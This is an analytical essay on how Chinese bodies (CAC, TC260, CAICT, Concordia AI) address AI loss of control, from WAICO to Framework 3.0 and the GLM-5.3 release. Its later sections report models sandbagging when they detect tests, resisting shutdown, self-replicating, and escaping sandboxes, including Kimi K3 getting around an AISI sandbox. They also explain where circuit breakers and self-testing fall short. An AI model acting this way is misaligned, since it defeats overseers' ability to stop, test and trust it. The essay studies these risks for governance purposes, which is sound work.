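The CAC's initiative concerns the global governance of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person approving each step. An agent with access to the internet and a company's accounts has far more ways to escape control than a chatbot that only answers questions, so the initiative was the natural place to address loss of control in detail. Costigan singled out a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The principle appeals to governments that dislike foreign rules, but it would be harder to apply to an agent that copied itself onto servers in another country, because one state's permissive rules could then create risks for another.

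Agents were the theme of the conference. In forums that Samm Sacks of New America attended, participants discussed whether an agent should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers so that authorities could monitor them. Identity numbers would help establish whose robot caused an accident, but they would be less useful against an agent that hides what it is doing.

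A report on AI safety published in November 2025 by the World Internet Conference, which the CAC itself organises, had been much more specific. Zeng Yi of CnAISDA and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 experts contributed. According to AI Safety in China, the experts warned of danger to "even human survival". They discussed cyberattacks, misuse of AI in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

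They began by objecting that only a few countries take part in cross-border testing of frontier models. They proposed a framework centred on the UN instead, with joint restrictions on AI in weapons-related fields and shared tools for testing and early warning. Emergency protocols could be used to suspend dangerous experiments and halt a model's deployment once someone identified a catastrophic risk.

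Xi's speech and the experts' report both use the terms "early warning" and "emergency response", but only the experts specified what an emergency response would do. The institution they proposed also differs from WAICO, which is open to any country and says it supports the UN but stands outside the UN system. WAICO promises to avoid unnecessary constraints, while the experts' institution could stop a deployment.

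The report shows that such ideas can appear under the CAC's auspices, but it is weak evidence that the CAC holds them. Concordia AI thought the report might influence the regulator, but noted that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

### What Chinese leaders mean by loss of control

Arcesati doubts that by 失控 ("loss of control") Xi means the danger that concerns alignment researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy has variously meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. In that sense, people could lose control by handing too many decisions to a machine that obeys them. Arcesati still thinks Xi was probably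 referring to AI systems that go wrong, and allows that he may be more worried than before about unpredictable behaviour.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) goes further and equates human control, in China, with control by party bodies such as the CAC. This is a plausible description of who would control AI. It is less useful for judging what Xi fears, because a party that insists on being in charge also has reason to dislike AI that nobody can control.

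Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, observed that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last or as one item in a list. Xi gave it a prominent place in the speech, and had also dwelt on it at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and connects it with the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, in her account, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as somebody else's problem. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, since a country that wants to sell its models abroad benefits from sounding responsible.

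The Asia Society contributors disagree with one another. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin left the same conference expecting proposals about loss of control to gain little support. His contacts close to the regulators described safety as a matter of security and control of information. He found that the laboratories treated safety as a set of rules to comply with and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

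Graylin relies on private conversations, which outsiders can't check, but a public document supports him. In November 2025, CAICT, the government-linked testing institute, ranked loss of control from human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority. It judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

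Triolo and Graylin may both be right, because Triolo's evidence comes from a leader's speech and a growing community of safety researchers, while Graylin's comes from the regulators and companies that would have to act on the speech. Chinese officials often take their cue from a phrase of Xi's, so priorities set in 2025 could change quickly. A requirement to test for the behaviours that alignment researchers worry about, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, would count against Arcesati's doubts, but tighter rules on content or data would not.

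Graylin thinks proposals against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons have better prospects. Official texts partly support his view. A government white paper on arms control, also from November 2025, described the dangers of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believed it was the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight these dangers.

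### Safety testing or market access

Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO could make AI safer for everyone who uses Chinese models if it encouraged stricter testing. Open Chinese models are cheap and increasingly common abroad, and studies have found that the safeguards on some leading ones are easier to bypass with prompts than those on comparable Western models.

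There is some demand for international cooperation on evaluating AI models. Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard on safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres asked for mutually recognised standards on model testing, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global. Earlier in July, CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their means of evaluating models, but at a UN agency's summit in Geneva. China can evidently pursue the idea outside WAICO, and nobody has yet assigned it to WAICO.

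Blablová's main assessment is that WAICO looks mostly like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. It may help China gain more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN, and channels for Chinese AI. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, expects it to normalise state control of information as officials from member countries attend the training and take the standards home. Schaefer sees it as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology.

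China's promises so far fit the sceptics' account better. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs, and a weather early-warning system for developing countries. In November, Guo described WAICO's work as practical cooperation and capacity-building and did not mention safety.

China's pursuit of influence could still improve safety. A health ministry in a member country has good reason to ask whether a model will leak patient records or obey an attacker, and a supplier that wants the contract has good reason to run the tests. Buyers are much less likely to ask whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or hide its abilities from an examiner, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Market access therefore gives China a motive to test for reliability, but somebody would have to require tests for the gravest frontier risks.

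Open models make the conflict sharper. WAICO is supposed to support them, and Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in his speech. Yet Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how, and laboratory leaders told Graylin that they felt no official pressure to close their models. Limits would keep some dangerous capabilities from spreading, but Chatham House points out that they would also make Chinese AI less attractive to the countries WAICO is trying to recruit.

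## 2025–2026: the revised safety frameworks and the testing of Chinese models

TC260, the standards committee behind Framework 1.0, revised the document in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Each revision covered loss of control in more detail, but compliance stayed voluntary. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories and testing bodies had begun to measure some of the dangers the framework lists.

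### Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 in September 2025 together with CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cybersecurity emergencies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as much fuller than the first version, covering nearly thirty risks.

In Framework 1.0, TC260 had called for testing based on risk levels without defining the levels. In 2.0 it named three factors for grading risk: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. It left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, and ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The scheme also suits products better than frontier models, because two of the three factors concern use. A model that has just finished training has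 no users yet, but this is when its developer most needs to know whether it is safe to release.

The section on open models was new. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from models with open weights, the downloadable numbers that make a model work. TC260 worried that defects in an open model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". Its only technical remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer rightly call this "unsatisfying", because such an assessment helps an honest company that builds on someone else's model but does nothing about a criminal who removes the safeguards.

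AI Safety in China summarised a later proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, for a permanent centre that would assess open models and sort them into three tiers by capability and by how far they can spread. The top tier would hold models that pose serious threats if used maliciously. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

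TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The phrase refers here to dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people. TC260 specifically warned that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One of its remedies, as in Framework 1.0, was to keep sensitive material out of training data. That would not be enough by itself, because a model can retrieve a document that was not in its training data.

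TC260 also expanded the scenario in which AI itself escapes control. In the new version, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 2.0 also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

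In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to cut the system off quickly. These measures fit the danger much better than the emergency measures in Framework 1.0. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

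TC260 did not address loss of control in all of its work. On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, it released guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, and AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in them. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, sort incidents into four levels of severity, and direct companies to notify regulators of significant ones. If a company's own model copied itself out of a data centre, the closest category for reporting it would be cyberattack, which does not clearly cover such an incident.

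Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, despite its official English translation. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 had mapped out the standards needed for Framework 1.0 within four months, and some were in effect by October 2025. Those dealt with labelling AI-generated content, so they are weak evidence of how quickly rules on weapons or loss of control might follow.

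### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week. It drafted the text with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

In a new passage, the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. It says people need to watch whether the pace and direction of the technology will go beyond human foresight and control. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, had used very similar words in Shanghai a year earlier. Framework 1.0 had treated AI's escape from control as a future risk, but Framework 3.0 describes one possible cause as already visible.

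Preventing loss of control is the last of five principles in Framework 3.0. The principle dates from 2.0, but its wording in 3.0 seems to draw heavily on Xi's. TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the four measures Xi listed in July. It also repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control, and gives AI agents that behave uncontrollably as its leading example.

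In the introduction to the principles, TC260 calls for active research into consensus guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. The call is one clause in a long paragraph that also makes innovation the first priority, and TC260 sets no date for the guidelines and does not say who would write them. The principle on international cooperation names WAICO as an authoritative and open platform for work on governance rules and technical standards. WAICO could therefore be the place to negotiate the guidelines, although TC260 does not make that connection.

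TC260 gives agents far more space. They have their own group of risks, which includes excessive permissions, faulty planning, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. They also have a nine-page appendix on risk management, three times as long as the appendix on grading risks. Most of the listed agent risks could come from an attacker or an ordinary bug. 失控 ("loss of control") also keeps its double meaning. In a passage on groups of robots, it refers to a single machine that malfunctions and disrupts the rest.

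TC260 is more candid about open models than it was in 2025. It says people can remove, weaken or bypass their safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. CCTV reported that the framework also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models. Companies may follow these prohibitions because regulators could enforce them, but the criminals TC260 worried about in 2025 have no reason to comply.

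### From a listed risk to a duty

TC260 left deception out of Framework 1.0. Framework 3.0 lists several behaviours under the heading of models that depart from expectations. These include performing badly on purpose when the model recognises a test, so that its examiners underestimate it, continuing to work after its operator tells it to stop, and taking permissions and resources without authorisation.

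TC260 cites industry reports that some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down, or lowered their performance and concealed their actions once they detected a test. Other models reportedly broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 rightly concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests. It classifies these cases as inherent risks, which belong to the technology itself, but still places AI's escape from human control in a separate group of derived risks, which affect society and ethics.

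TC260 has specific technical countermeasures for inherent risks and separate safety guidelines for model developers. The general principle on loss of control adds monitoring, warning and emergency response. The circuit breaker from Framework 2.0 is the obvious tool for a model that won't stop, provided that it works from outside the model and the model cannot alter it. It is of little use against a model that hides its abilities, because nobody knows there is a reason to use it. The developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or some way to see what the model is computing.

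The developer is the first party responsible. TC260 divides safety duties among developers, service providers and users, and only the developer can retrain the model or examine it before anyone else has access. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described three layers of checking in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The design is sensible, but it starts with the company's own test, which a deceptive model would have had the most opportunity to learn to pass.

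The second layer is also optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, as The Straits Times reports, but do not require them to. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies. A developer that found that its model was hiding abilities would therefore have good reasons to act, including its standing with the CAC, but the framework would not oblige it to tell anyone or delay the release.

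Other Chinese rules only partly fill the gap. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 provides that the state will improve risk monitoring and safety oversight for AI, but AI Safety in China found no new duties for developers in it. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That would cover an agent that ignores a stop instruction during a task, but it may not cover a model that underperforms in a laboratory.

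A general AI law could create a firmer duty. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed one that would require developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, according to AI Safety in China. The Foreign Ministry's senior AI official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation. It is unclear whether that legislation would include the scholars' clause.

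### Testing in practice

CAICT, the government-linked testing institute, published a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. It added a frontier safety category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The results CAICT published in 2025 had dealt only with hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to AI Safety in China. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported CAICT's finding that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

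CAICT's first results for 2026 showed that agents running on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of its new list, and it was unclear when the rest would follow, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also doesn't name the models it tests, so governments can't use the results to choose a supplier, and developers of models that perform poorly face no public embarrassment.

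In a more revealing experiment on loss of control, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 language models the role of agents and watched whether they would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario the system came under a sudden heavy load, and in another the agent's own computing resources shrank. The researchers split the process into four steps: the model recognises that something needs doing, forms an intention to copy itself, makes a working copy, and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. AI Safety in China reported that more than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". Copying in response to shrinking resources is the more worrying result because it looks more like self-preservation, whereas copying under heavy load may only be an excessive attempt to keep the system running. Both situations were artificial, so the share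 of models is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The laboratory and Concordia AI had already set out how a developer should respond to such a result. Under their risk management framework for frontier AI, published in July 2025, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment if a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line. These thresholds bind only developers who adopt them. TC260 has never tied a test result to a decision in this way. In the first tests under the framework, no model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

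Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began by scoring models in four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines measures of dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index, so a model's index can rise as it becomes more capable, even if its safeguards have not changed. The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. This is roughly what one would expect from developers' incentives. A developer can train a model to refuse requests about weapons and easily check that it does. Training a model not to deceive its examiners is harder, and so is confirming that the training worked.

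By August, Concordia AI had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so new tests could account for part of the increase. That same month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, had got around a sandbox the institute had built to test it, The Straits Times reports. TC260 described this kind of behaviour a few weeks later.

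Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged on state television, in the broadcast that CNR republished, that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are all basic safety concerns, and if China does not regularly test even guardrails, its regulators are unlikely to be checking models for deception.

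TC260 took a step that could help in March 2026, when it set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads the group, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a national security evaluation centre and a research institute of the police ministry. At the first meeting, AI Safety in China reported, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results between countries. The Action Plan had already proposed mutual recognition in a clause on helping developing countries. Zhou's laboratory tests for self-replication, so he presumably knows what such a test should contain. However, TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, include agent safety, risk grading and guardrails, but not mutual recognition or loss of control. Other countries would also want to know which models a Chinese laboratory had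 tested, and how, before they accepted its results, so anonymous scores would not be enough.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, which it usually releases, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the model was nearly as good at hacking as its American rivals and had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs.

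The delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can run the model freely. This protection is temporary, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The company argues, fairly, that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models had hindered its work.

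Staged release is the most practical Chinese response to open-model risk so far, and it goes well beyond the remedy in Framework 2.0. But the company chose it voluntarily, and a competitor with an equally capable model could publish the weights immediately. New Chinese export controls on AI followed in October, though AI Safety in China argued that they would not end open-weight models.

### The CAC's warning and the talks with the United States

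In September 2026, the CAC warned about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. AI Safety in China covered the warning on 10 September, four days before Framework 3.0 came out. The warning creates no duty to test, but because the CAC writes binding rules, it is a better guide than TC260's guidance to what regulators may soon ask of developers.

The warning came just before a meeting between Xi and President Donald Trump. The two countries had opened a dialogue on AI in May, and fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chinese officials also had a more immediate worry. The Straits Times reported that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

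These talks could reach developers that TC260 and WAICO cannot, because an agreement between the two governments could cover the leading laboratories in both countries. It could also settle practical questions the frameworks leave open, such as whom to call when a model escapes or whether each side will accept the other's tests. In mid-October, after the summit, AI Safety in China still treated the next step in the AI talks as an open question.
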